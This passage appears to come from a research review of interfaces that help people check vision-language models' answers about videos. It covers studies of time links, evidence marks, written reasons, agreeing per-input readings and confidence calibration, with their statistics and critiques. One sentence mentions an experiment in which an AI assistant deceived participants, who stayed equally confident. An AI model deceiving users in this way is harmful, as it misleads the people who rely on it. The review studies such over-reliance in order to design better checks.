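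Studies of text also show that people skip checks that take little effort. Columbia Journalism Review describes participants who scanned an AI's citations for news outlets they trusted, often without opening the links. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of information search with a chatbot, some participants accepted replies unchecked although they had fact-checking tools, and others checked replies with the same chatbot. A timestamp next to a video answer could have the same effect as a citation. It makes the answer look checkable, which a user may take as a reason not to check it.

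### Finding the passage in a half-hour video

In *VideoTrail*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension designed to make videos easier to search. It adds a map of the video to YouTube's page. A multimodal model, mainly Gemini 3 Flash, divides the video into a few segments, then splits those into smaller ones, up to four levels deep. Each segment has a title, a still frame and, depending on the kind of video, keywords or a summary. Clicking a segment starts playback there. Users can also type a question, and the tool highlights the relevant segments on the map instead of writing an answer. Preparing a 30-minute video takes about seven minutes, so the map has to be made in advance.

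The researchers recruited the 16 participants, aged 18 to 30, through Harvard mailing lists. Each participant answered four questions about one video with VideoTrail and four about another with ordinary YouTube. The researchers balanced the order and which video went with which tool. The four videos were a travel vlog, a recipe, a product review and an advice video, each about 35 minutes long. Participants had to summarise the video, find a particular segment, explain a claim and compare two concepts. With YouTube, they could use all its features, including the AI chat, which three of them tried.

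| | Accuracy with VideoTrail compared with YouTube | Time compared with YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the video | Both 100% | 7 seconds less |
| Find a segment | 12.5 points higher | 22 seconds less |
| Explain a claim | 17.2 points higher | 21 seconds less |
| Compare two concepts | 11.5 points higher | No difference |
| All four questions | 11.6 points higher | 50 seconds less |

The overall gains were statistically significant for both accuracy (p < 0.001) and time (p = 0.035). On individual questions, the only significant gains were in accuracy on the comparison and in time on explaining a claim. Participants thought aloud while they worked, which made them slower than they would be in private. They also had a five-minute lesson in VideoTrail just before using it, and they knew it was the new tool under test, which may have raised its ratings more than its accuracy.

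The study tested how well people find passages, not whether they catch an AI's errors. Participants were there to search and had no wrong answer to accept or reject, so we don't know whether they would have searched if an answer had already been on the screen. A saving of 50 seconds across four questions is also modest when an assistant answers at once. It might persuade someone who already doubts the answer to check it, but any search takes more effort than accepting the answer, so someone without doubts has little reason to try.

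The map makes it easier to check an answer against the video, but users may read the map instead of watching. One participant said of the titles and summaries, "I don't even need to click on the video." That is useful when choosing what to watch. But an AI summary, like the scene graphs in the Berlin mock-ups, may repeat the error in an AI answer, and a user may compare the two without watching the video. If a log records only whether the user opened the right segment on the map, this comparison would look like a check, so the log should also record whether the clip played.

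## Pointing to the moments and objects behind an answer

VideoTrail's map covers a whole video, so its users still have to choose where to look. An interface can narrow the choice by marking only the moments or objects that support one answer. For example, if a model answers that the person turned on the lamp before opening the notebook, the interface could mark those two moments.

| Form of evidence | What the user sees | What it leaves out |
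|---|---|---|
| Segment bars | A coloured bar under the player's timeline for each event, which starts playback there when clicked | What to look for in the segment |
| Time links | "0:14" beside the lamp and "0:21" beside the notebook | Where each passage ends |
| Object and action scores | "Lamp 0.95, switch on 0.40" | Where in the picture the lamp is |
| Boxes | A rectangle round the lamp on a still frame | What happened before and after the frame |
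| Heat map | Warm colours over the parts of a frame that the model weighted most | What the model took from those parts |

Such marks are useful for checking claims that something happened. A user who clicks a bar and sees no lamp come on knows that either the answer or the mark is wrong. The marks can't support an answer that something never happened, because there is no moment to mark.

There are three ways to produce the marks. A VLM can write a time as part of its answer, but that time is generated text like the rest and may be wrong. Software can also mark the frames or regions where the model's attention weights are highest. These weights are numbers that set how much each frame or region counts at a given step. Finally, engineers can build the system so that it computes the answer from the evidence it displays.

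### True and mismatched evidence for cooking videos

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested marks of the last kind. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut the orange on the plate. The system used two models rather than a VLM. A neural network labelled each frame with actions, objects and locations from a list of 28, and a probabilistic model combined the labels over time to find the segments most likely to contain the activity. The evidence on the screen came from the probabilistic model, so it reflected how the system reached its answer from the labels, but not how the neural network chose those labels.

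Segment bars under the player marked the relevant parts of the video. When a participant selected a bar, the interface showed a score from 0 to 1 for the action, the object and the location, along with the three combinations the system ranked most likely.

The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 40 to each of four groups. All participants could play the videos.

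| Group | System's answer | Evidence | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Hidden | None | 38 |
| Answer only | Shown | None | 40 |
| Faithful evidence | Shown | The system's own, for this query | 38 |
| Mismatched evidence | Shown | The system's own, for a different query | 40 |

For the mismatched group, the researchers checked that none of the borrowed evidence happened to be helpful. Each participant judged 20 queries, five on each of four videos, with no time limit, and saw the correct answer after each one. The system was right on 16 of the 20.

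The paper shows the group averages in charts and gives the test results in its text.

| Compared with answer only | Errors | Time per query | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful evidence | Fewer (p < 0.05) | Less (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.01) |
| Mismatched evidence | More (p < 0.001) | Less (p < 0.001) | Lower (p < 0.05) |
| No AI | No significant difference | No significant difference | – |

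Seeing only the system's answer gave people no measurable benefit over watching the video without AI. With faithful evidence, people made fewer errors than the group without AI (p < 0.01), but with mismatched evidence they made more errors than that group (p < 0.05).

Nourani and colleagues suggest that people shown mismatched evidence either came to distrust the answers and dismissed them quickly, or lost motivation and put in less effort. The bars may also have sent people to the wrong part of the video. Suppose the system correctly answers that the person cut the orange, but the bar marks a segment where the person washes a pan. A participant who watches only that segment sees no cutting and answers no. This would explain the extra errors, the lower agreement and the shorter times.

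Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy fit this second account slightly better. At the end of the study, the estimates did not differ significantly between the groups (F(2,115) = 1.9), whereas a general loss of trust should have lowered them in the mismatched group. But everyone had seen the correct answers, which probably kept the estimates similar. The study did not measure which parts of the videos people played, so its results can't show which account is right.

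### Confirming right answers or catching wrong ones

The researchers conclude that faithful evidence helped people notice when the system was wrong. Their reported results don't establish this, because the results don't separate queries the system got right from those it got wrong. People agreed with the system more often and made fewer errors, which together mean that they accepted more of its right answers. But they may have caught more of its wrong answers, fewer, or the same number, as these invented counts show.

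| | Right answers accepted (of 16) | Wrong answers accepted (of 4) | Agreement (of 20) | Correct verdicts (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 14 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Evidence, more errors caught | 16 | 1 | 17 | 19 |
| Evidence, same errors caught | 16 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Evidence, fewer errors caught | 16 | 3 | 19 | 17 |

In all three rows with evidence, agreement and accuracy are higher than with the answer alone. With mismatched evidence, agreement was lower and people made more errors, so they rejected more right answers, which is under-reliance. Like the results in those three rows, these don't show whether people accepted more or fewer wrong answers.

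When every question has just two possible answers, a reader can recover the missing figure from the averages. If w is the share of the system's answers that are wrong:

share of wrong answers accepted = (agreement − accuracy + w) ÷ 2w

In the first row of the table, agreement and accuracy are both 80 percent and w is 20 percent, so the formula gives 50 percent, or two of the four wrong answers. At that value of w, misreading either average by one percentage point changes the result by 2.5 points, so values read from a chart give only a rough estimate.

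The best-supported result is that faithful evidence helped people confirm right answers, and do it faster. The shorter times don't prove that people found the passage faster, since mismatched evidence also sped them up. But people with faithful evidence were both faster and more accurate, and the most natural explanation is that the bars led them to the right passage.

In a second task, the three groups that had seen the system's answers predicted how it would answer 20 new queries about new videos, and whether it would be right, without seeing any of its output. Evidence made no significant difference to how well they predicted its answers (F(2,115) = 0.64) or to how often they expected it to be right (F(2,115) = 0.40). So the marks helped people with the query on the screen, but did not measurably teach them when the system tends to fail. The researchers suspect that the four mistakes each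 participant had seen were too few to learn from.

In the same group's later anchoring experiment, explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes people made, so another study would need to confirm the benefit of faithful evidence.

### Foreseeing errors from heat maps and boxes

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) separated a system's right answers from its wrong ones, but it used photographs rather than video. Its 90 participants saw a photograph and a question, predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and only then saw its answer. The system, based on a 2017 design, picked each answer from a list of 3,000.

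Fifteen people saw no evidence. The other five groups, also of 15, each saw a different kind before predicting:

- a heat map of the model's attention
- a heat map that they could redraw after their first prediction, to see whether the answer changed
- a map that highlighted whole objects
- boxes, a scene graph and a short text
- all of the explanations together

These groups alternated between blocks of five trials with evidence and blocks without it. In all, participants made predictions in 10,513 trials, and none of the questions could be answered with yes, no or a count.

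Overall, people with evidence predicted more accurately than people without it (p = 0.0001). The gain was significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). One of the questions was what some girls were skating inside of. If the heat map covered only the girls, it would give a viewer a reason to expect a wrong answer, and the photograph and question alone would not.

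Those p-values are probably too small. The chi-squared test treats every trial as independent, but each person contributed many trials. The 15 people without evidence contributed 4,124 (about 275 each), and the 15 who saw all the explanations contributed 846 (about 56 each). A few people who were unusually good or bad at predicting could have shifted a whole group's result.

Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. People who gave higher ratings predicted better when the system was right but worse when it was wrong, probably because a convincing explanation leads people to expect a right answer. Explanations could therefore help people foresee errors on average even while the highest-rated ones misled them. A designer who kept only the highest-rated explanations might remove the ones that best warn of a mistake.

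People who saw all the evidence predicted no more accurately than the other groups with evidence, and in interviews some said there was too much information or that the explanations contradicted each other. People who could redraw the heat map were more confident than the other groups but predicted less accurately.

Two features of the study limit what video designers can learn from it. To produce the boxes, scene graphs and texts, the software used the model's attention to filter labels that people had written for the photographs, and a new clip has no such labels. Participants also predicted errors without seeing the model's answer, whereas someone using a VLM reads a fluent answer first. Neither 2020 study tested whether the evidence can outweigh an answer people have already read.

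### A relevant moment may not be the one the model used

Later work has mostly tested the models rather than their users, and it shows that marking the right moment in a video doesn't necessarily explain the answer. Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, built a test called NExT-GQA from existing questions about everyday videos. Thirty annotators marked the moments needed to answer 8,911 questions about 1,557 videos. The marked segments average about seven seconds, in videos of about 40 seconds.

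A model scores on a question only if it answers correctly and cites the right moment. The cited moment counts as right if:

seconds of the cited segment inside the marked one ÷ length of the cited segment ≥ 0.5

Suppose the marked segment runs from 0:10 to 0:16 and the model cites 0:12 to 0:20. Four of the eight cited seconds fall inside the segment, so the citation just passes. Citing all 40 seconds would fail, since only six of them fall inside. A citation can pass even if it starts late, but a user who clicks a link to 0:12 could miss something that happened at 0:11. A product should therefore start playback a few seconds before the cited time.

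The best model at answering, FrozenBiLM, gave the right answer to 69.1 percent of the questions but gave both the right answer and the right moment for only 15.8 percent. People, tested on a tenth of the questions, managed 93.3 and 82.1 percent. (The paper's introduction describes the 16 percent as a share of the model's right answers. By the paper's own definition it is a share of all questions, so about 23 percent of the right answers came with the right moment.)

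FrozenBiLM did not output the moments behind its answers. The researchers took them from its attention weights, so the low score could mean that attention weights are a poor measure of what the model used. For this reason, they also changed which frames the models received.

| What the model received | FrozenBiLM | Temp[CLIP], a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from the whole video | 69.1% | 59.4% |
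| Only frames inside the marked segment | 68.5% | 59.8% |
| Only frames outside the marked segment | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| No video (a version trained on text alone) | 56.7% | 50.3% |

Guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time. When the frames that contain the evidence were removed from the video, both models' scores fell by less than one point. Most of their success came from the wording of the questions and answers, and much of the rest from general features of the scene.

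In one of the paper's videos, a baby picks up a present and moves to the sofa. All the models, including one that saw no video, correctly answered that the baby did this to unwrap it. When asked why torn wrapping paper lay near the sofa, they answered that a man had torn it, when in fact a boy had thrown it there. An interface could correctly link the first answer to the moment the baby unwraps the present, even though a model can give that answer without seeing the video.

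A moment can therefore be relevant without being a faithful explanation of the answer, and the reverse is also possible. Relevance usually matters more to a user who has the clip, because it makes checking quick. Faithfulness matters when the marked moment looks wrong. A faithful mark is then a sign that the model relied on the wrong part of the video. An unfaithful one, like the mismatched evidence in the cooking study, gives no information about the answer and may lead the user to reject one that is right. The user can't tell from the screen whether a mark is faithful.

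Models have improved at finding relevant moments. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) still uses the combined score as its main measure, and *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports 32.1 percent for its 7B model, about twice FrozenBiLM's score. The same method reached 72.8 and 75.6 percent answer accuracy on two other base models. If the 7B model's accuracy is similar, more than half of its right answers still lack the right moment. Even a perfect combined score would not prove that a model used the moments it marked, because it could answer from patterns learned in training and find a matching moment afterwards.

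### Links and trust in AI search

Evidence from text answers suggests that links raise trust whether or not they are good, so a wrong link may mislead users who don't click it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 adults, a sample representative of the United States. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine search queries, on topics from gun control to vaccine schedules. Some saw answers without references, while others saw answers with references that could be valid, broken or invented. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, using a seven-point scale.

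References raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer, and invalid references did so as much as valid ones. The effect was larger for people with less education. But Li and Aral varied the references, not the truth of the answers, and participants gave ratings rather than deciding whether to rely on an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that references made people accept more false answers.

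*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found the same pattern with a commercial chatbot whose answers came with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, but trust was lower when participants had checked the citations. Checking may have revealed bad citations, or people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to check.

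Time links could work better than text links, because the user already has the video open and can see where a link leads in a few seconds. But a wrong time link looks the same as a right one until the user clicks it. An interface could play the cited passage automatically beside the answer, so that users could spot a bad link without clicking. Designers would have to test whether people watch it.

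### What ratings of explanations miss

Rating studies are common because they are easier to run than studies of what people accept. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example with *TraCE*, a system that builds its answers from the evidence it displays. It tracks how points in the picture move from frame to frame and sorts the paths into recurring movements, such as a repeated rise and fall. For each possible answer, it scores how well the movements, objects and scenes in the video match what that answer requires, then picks the answer with the highest score. The explanation shows the items that contributed most.

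This design lets researchers test whether the displayed movements affect the answer. When they removed the top 5 percent of movements, accuracy fell by 11.9 percentage points on TOMATO, a test of reasoning about time, and by 40.5 points on STAR, the benchmark used in the Berlin workshop. Removing the same share at random lowered it by 4.3 and 1.3 points. This is good evidence of faithfulness, and much better evidence than a highlighted region alone could provide.

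In the user study on video questions, 50 people each made ten comparisons. In each one, they saw a clip, a question, the model's answer and two explanations, and chose the explanation that better helped them understand why the model gave that answer. They preferred TraCE's explanations to ones that described movements in words in 70.4 percent of comparisons, and to ones based on body poses in 85.6 percent.

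Lee and colleagues used only questions that both models had answered correctly, so that answer quality wouldn't influence the ratings. This makes the comparison fair, but participants never saw a wrong answer, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations would help someone reject one. This system was right on only 37.0 percent of TOMATO questions and 55.4 percent of STAR questions, so the study left out a common case, and the one in which a user would most need help. In the photograph study, higher ratings went with worse predictions when the answer was wrong. Lee and colleagues also had no group that saw only the answer, so the preferred explanation may still be no better than none.

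In a separate study on recognising actions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a displayed movement matched what happened in four clips. As a check that other rating studies could copy, the researchers sometimes swapped in a movement chosen at random. TraCE's average rating fell from 4.22 to 2.67 after the swap, so people could tell a matching movement from a random one. The average for the pose-based explanations barely changed, from 2.52 to 2.55. People apparently could not read those explanations well enough to notice that they were wrong, and a user who can't notice that will not learn much about the answer from them.

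Another example from the paper suggests how faithful evidence could help users spot a wrong answer. The model labelled a clip of someone pushing an object from right to left as "opening a bottle", largely because it had detected a bottle cap. A user who saw "bottle cap" near the top of the explanation might realise that the model had judged by the object and ignored the movement. Another user might take the bottle cap as proof that the answer was right. The paper doesn't test which reaction is more common.

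## Adding written reasons and separate readings of each input

With a label such as "bottle cap", the user has to work out how the cap relates to the answer. The model can explain the connection in a written reason of a sentence or two. It can also read each kind of input separately, so that the user sees what it concluded from the picture alone and from the sound alone. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested both features in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, though with used cars instead of videos.

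### Judging used-car prices with GPT-5.1

The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high, using photographs and specifications such as mileage and registration year. They had to spend at least 20 seconds on each advertisement and received no feedback on their answers. Three independent car experts set the correct answers.

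OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had judged every car three times in advance: from the photographs and price, from the specifications and price, and from everything together. The judgement from everything together was the AI's advice, and all participants saw it. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays:

- the advice alone
- the advice and the two separate readings
- the advice and a written reason for it
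- the advice and the two separate readings, each of the three with its own reason

The reasons were at most 60 words long. Software rejected, for example, any reason for the photo reading that mentioned mileage and any reason for the specification reading that mentioned paint. The researchers also told the model not to reveal any conflict between the separate readings in its reason for the overall advice.

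They then chose 64 car advertisements. The two readings agreed for half of them and disagreed for the rest. The advice was right for 24 of the 32 advertisements in each half, so agreement gave no clue to whether it was right. Each participant received 12 right and four wrong pieces of advice, split in the same proportions. Without this balance, the advice might have been worse when the readings disagreed, and the researchers couldn't have told whether people rejected more of it because of the disagreement or because it was worse.

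### More acceptance, hardly better judgement

The table gives the results for each display. The last column, d', measures how well people separated right advice from wrong, and is calculated here from each group's pooled verdicts.

| Display | Decision accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 |
| With separate readings | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 |
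| With a written reason | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 |
| With both | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 |

Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75 percent of the time, eight percentage points more than the group with the richest display. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5 percent of cases, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the AI made people more accurate.

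With the richest display, people accepted right advice 9.6 percentage points more often than with the plainest, and rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. They mostly became more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their d', which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, rose from 0.31 to 0.38, but that increase is only about half its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

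Decision accuracy still rose, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If the same rates held for an AI with accuracy p, the richest display would change decision accuracy, in percentage points, by:

9.6p − 8.4(1 − p)

This is zero when p, the AI's accuracy, is about 47 percent, and below that the richer display would do harm. An AI below that level does worse than a coin toss on a question with two possible answers, but on hard open-ended questions about a video it can still do far better than guessing. Even at the study's accuracy of 75 percent, the richest display would do harm if accepting wrong advice were more than about 3.4 times as bad as rejecting right advice.

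### Which effects passed their tests

The researchers preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They predicted the direction of each effect and used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in that direction.

| Prediction | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readings raise decision accuracy | 2.2 points higher | 0.074 |
| Written reasons raise decision accuracy | 2.9 points higher | 0.025 |
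| Separate readings help more when they come with reasons | Slightly in that direction | 0.304 |
| Separate readings help more when they disagree | In the opposite direction | 0.885 |

Only the effect of written reasons was statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for testing four hypotheses. The study was large enough to reliably detect an average difference of 3.7 points, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. In an exploratory comparison, the richest display had a clearer gain of 5.1 points over the plainest (one-sided p = 0.009).

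The gains came from cases where the advice was right. Separate readings raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 percent (p = 0.004) but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent (p = 0.040). Written reasons raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent (p = 0.007), while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent (p = 0.515). That last drop may be due to chance, but the study had only a third as many cases with wrong advice as with right advice, so the result doesn't show that written reasons are harmless.

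### When the readings agree

Separate readings changed what people did only when the two readings agreed. The figures below combine the groups with and without written reasons.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Readings agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Readings agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Readings disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Readings disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

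When people could see that the readings agreed, they caught a third fewer of the AI's errors, but their decision accuracy rose by 3.8 points. How much the display raised acceptance depended on whether the readings agreed (p < 0.001). The figures for wrong advice are less certain because they come from only eight cars with agreeing readings and eight with disagreeing ones.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that people took agreement between the readings as proof, as if two inspectors had looked at the car separately. Suppose each reading is right 75 percent of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, they will be right in 90 percent of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 75 percent. Both readings came from GPT-5.1, so they could easily share mistakes.

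The experiment doesn't establish this explanation. People may have just followed the majority, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked at the separate readings. It was also reasonable for participants to trust agreement, since they had no way to know that the researchers had made it uninformative. Agreement might be a useful sign with another system.

The researchers had expected disagreement between the readings to make people more careful. But the interface didn't explain what a disagreement meant, and each reason supported only its own reading. The photo reading also tended to be that the price was reasonable, so people may have seen a conflict with the specifications as routine.

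Mishra and colleagues make three design suggestions, none of which they tested. The first is to show the separate readings only when they disagree. That would remove the persuasive display of agreement, although regular users might learn that no display means the readings agree. It might also achieve little, because showing disagreement changed nothing in this study. The second is to tell users what disagreement means for reliability, which requires the designer to measure whether the system is wrong more often when its readings conflict. The third is to explain the conflict between the readings instead of explaining each reading separately. For a car, the explanation might be that the photographs show a well-kept body but the mileage is high for the price.

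### Separate readings of a video

A video interface could show separately what a model concludes from the picture, the sound and the subtitles. Agreement among these readings would probably also persuade viewers, but the inputs are often less independent than they look. Subtitles usually transcribe the sound, so those two readings may agree because both rest on one sentence from one narrator. A caption added to the picture, like the false ones in VisualTrust, can distort the picture reading as well as the text reading, so three matching verdicts could all come from a single false caption.

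Many questions also concern only one input. It is rarely possible to tell from a soundtrack whether somebody closed a cabinet, so a model that has to answer yes or no from the sound alone will be guessing. In the car study, GPT-5.1 had to give a verdict from each input. A video interface should let the model report "nothing relevant heard", though the lamp example suggests that some models would guess anyway.

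The car results apply less well to how people handle conflicting readings of a video. Participants could see the photographs and specifications, but looking harder could not settle whether a price was fair, because that depends on what similar cars sell for. With a video, people can often settle the conflict by playing the clip. If the narrator says the lamp came on first but the picture reading puts the notebook first, the interface can link to the moment where they differ, and the user can see which is right. Disagreement might therefore be more useful for video than it was for cars.

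People would still have to play the video to check an answer. In the news-clip experiment in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller and Pierri, 2026), people with an assistant had watched the relevant passage for fewer than half of their answers. Seeing that the separate readings agree could reduce that share further by making the check seem unnecessary, but nobody appears to have tested this.

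### Written reasons that help people catch errors

Other studies of text also find that reasons make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people, in which explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers to difficult factual questions. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on that answer less than when they saw no explanation. These contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed in other ways too.

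This may help explain why disagreement had no effect in the car study. A car can look well kept and still be too expensive for its mileage, so conflicting readings don't prove that the overall advice is wrong. By contrast, Video-LLaMA's output in Berlin placed the plate both on the table and in the person's hand, so one of the two statements had to be false.

Readers can also catch errors when they can check the reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants checked a model's step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They detected 73.5 percent of errors when the steps were in plain text and 85.6 percent when an interactive graph laid them out, and they were about seven seconds faster with the graph. A reader can check a step in a calculation using only what is on the page, which isn't possible with a sentence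 about why a car is worth its price. The study compared ways of laying out reasons, so it doesn't show that giving reasons is better than giving only an answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check a model's answers. They showed high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The last column is again calculated from the pooled rates.

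| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

People who saw reasons on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. The figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only this version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Every version gave a higher d', the measure of that ability, than the answer alone, and the full reasoning gave a slightly higher d' than reasons on both sides. Each d' has a standard error of about 0.18, so the study is too small to rank them.

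A reason against an answer can also be uninformative. In the paper's example, the model had solved an integral correctly. Its case against the answer listed mistakes possible in such a calculation but identified none in the solution. For video, a useful objection would have to be specific to the clip, such as that no frame shows the notebook opening.

### Reasons beside the evidence

Studies that let participants consult the source are closer to the situation of a user who has the video clip. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the two documents behind each verdict. They named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not they saw an explanation. In early trial sessions without a time limit, people focused so much on the documents that they often ignored the AI, so the researchers had to redesign the task.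 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which summarises the same experiment, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance and that participants often used the documents to spot misleading explanations. But people who saw explanations used the documents less.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that adding a model's explanation to a source document made people rely more on the AI and made them worse at detecting its errors than when they had the document alone. Adding retrieved passages from the document instead made them rely on the AI less. Both additions made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy. A time link is the video counterpart of a retrieved passage, so if a designer has to choose, this result favours linking to the relevant moment over adding an explanation.

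Seeing an AI's reasoning can make people more likely to agree with it, even when they know something it doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant fact and knew that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they saw no reasoning and about 81 percent when they saw either brief or extensive reasoning. Someone who has watched a clip similarly has information the model lacks, because the model received only some of the frames.

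The best evidence on which faults people notice in a VLM's reasons comes from still images. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, with a short text and a model's explanation of whether the behaviour was acceptable. They had planted an error in most of these explanations and asked participants directly whether the one they saw contained an error. Participants flagged 69.0 percent of contradictions and 66.3 percent of invented details, but only 39.4 percent of omissions. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the explanations that had no planted error. Omissions were the most common fault in the unedited reasoning of the six VLMs the researchers examined.

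An omission is hard to catch because every statement in the written reason may be true. Qwen3-VL-32B could justify its answer about the lamp by accurately describing its four frames. A user who checked each statement against the clip would find no mistake and would have no sign that the frames skipped the moments when the person acted.

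## Showing confidence, explanation quality and known limits

Users who can't tell what a written explanation leaves out need another sign that the answer may be wrong. They can't rely on their own confidence, since people in Møller and Pierri's news-clip experiment were just as confident when the assistant was deceiving them. An interface can show how confident the model is, how sound its explanation is, or which mistakes it tends to make.

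### What a confidence score has to do

A confidence score must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones to help a user decide which answers to check. It should also be calibrated, meaning that it matches observed accuracy. For example, about 80 percent of the answers with a score of 80 percent should be right.

How well a confidence score is calibrated doesn't determine how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 67 of 100 answers right and gives every answer a score of 67 percent, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from the scores which answers to check. A model that gives every right answer 60 percent and every wrong one 55 percent is poorly calibrated, but a user who learned the pattern could catch every error.

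The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers and three bins.

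| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 20 | 50% | 45% (9) | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 61–85% | 30 | 75% | 60% (18) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Over 85% | 50 | 95% | 80% (40) | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13, so stated confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average. In this example the model is overconfident in every bin, though the ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Ten of its 33 wrong answers have confidence scores above 85 percent. A user who replayed only the clips for answers with lower scores would watch half the clips and still miss those ten errors.

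### Confidence that models put into words

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write one after its answer. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLMs this way and found most of them overconfident. The tests included VideoMMMU, a set of questions about videos, for which each model received 32 evenly spaced frames. On the hardest questions, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 had similar accuracy (41.7 and 40.8 percent), but o3's ECE was 0.09 and GPT-4.1's was 0.55. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence was about 96 percent. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration.

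*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier language models and found that, here too, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Several models scored worse than a baseline that answers at random but states calibrated confidence.

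Training can improve calibration. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to state one confidence for what they see in an image and another for their reasoning, which cut the ECE from 0.421 to 0.098. But in September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, showed that a low ECE can be misleading. They studied models trained by this method, including an 8B version with an average ECE of 0.081 over ten benchmarks. Before stating its confidence, each model writes a description of the image, its reasoning and an answer. The researchers tested whether the confidence depended on that text in four ways:

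- They swapped the description for a different one. The 8B model's confidence barely changed in 70 to 79 percent of comparisons. In the 4B version, it barely changed in 82 to 90 percent of comparisons when they swapped the description, and in 34 to 48 percent when they swapped the reasoning.
- They hid the text from the model. The 8B model's average confidence rose by about two percentage points, whereas it fell by about eight in the same model without the calibration training.
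- They looked for signs of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 57 percent of the 4B model's texts. Its confidence showed no systematic drop after them.
- They put a single error into the description, the reasoning or the answer. The 8B model's confidence was only 6.5 points lower on average than with the correct text, and errors in the description had the least effect.

The score still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After the training, a right answer from the 8B model had about a 77 percent chance of scoring higher than a wrong one, up from 56 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve this by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty, without checking whether it has read a particular image correctly. Another possibility is that the model bases its confidence directly on the image, which it could still see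 when its text was hidden.

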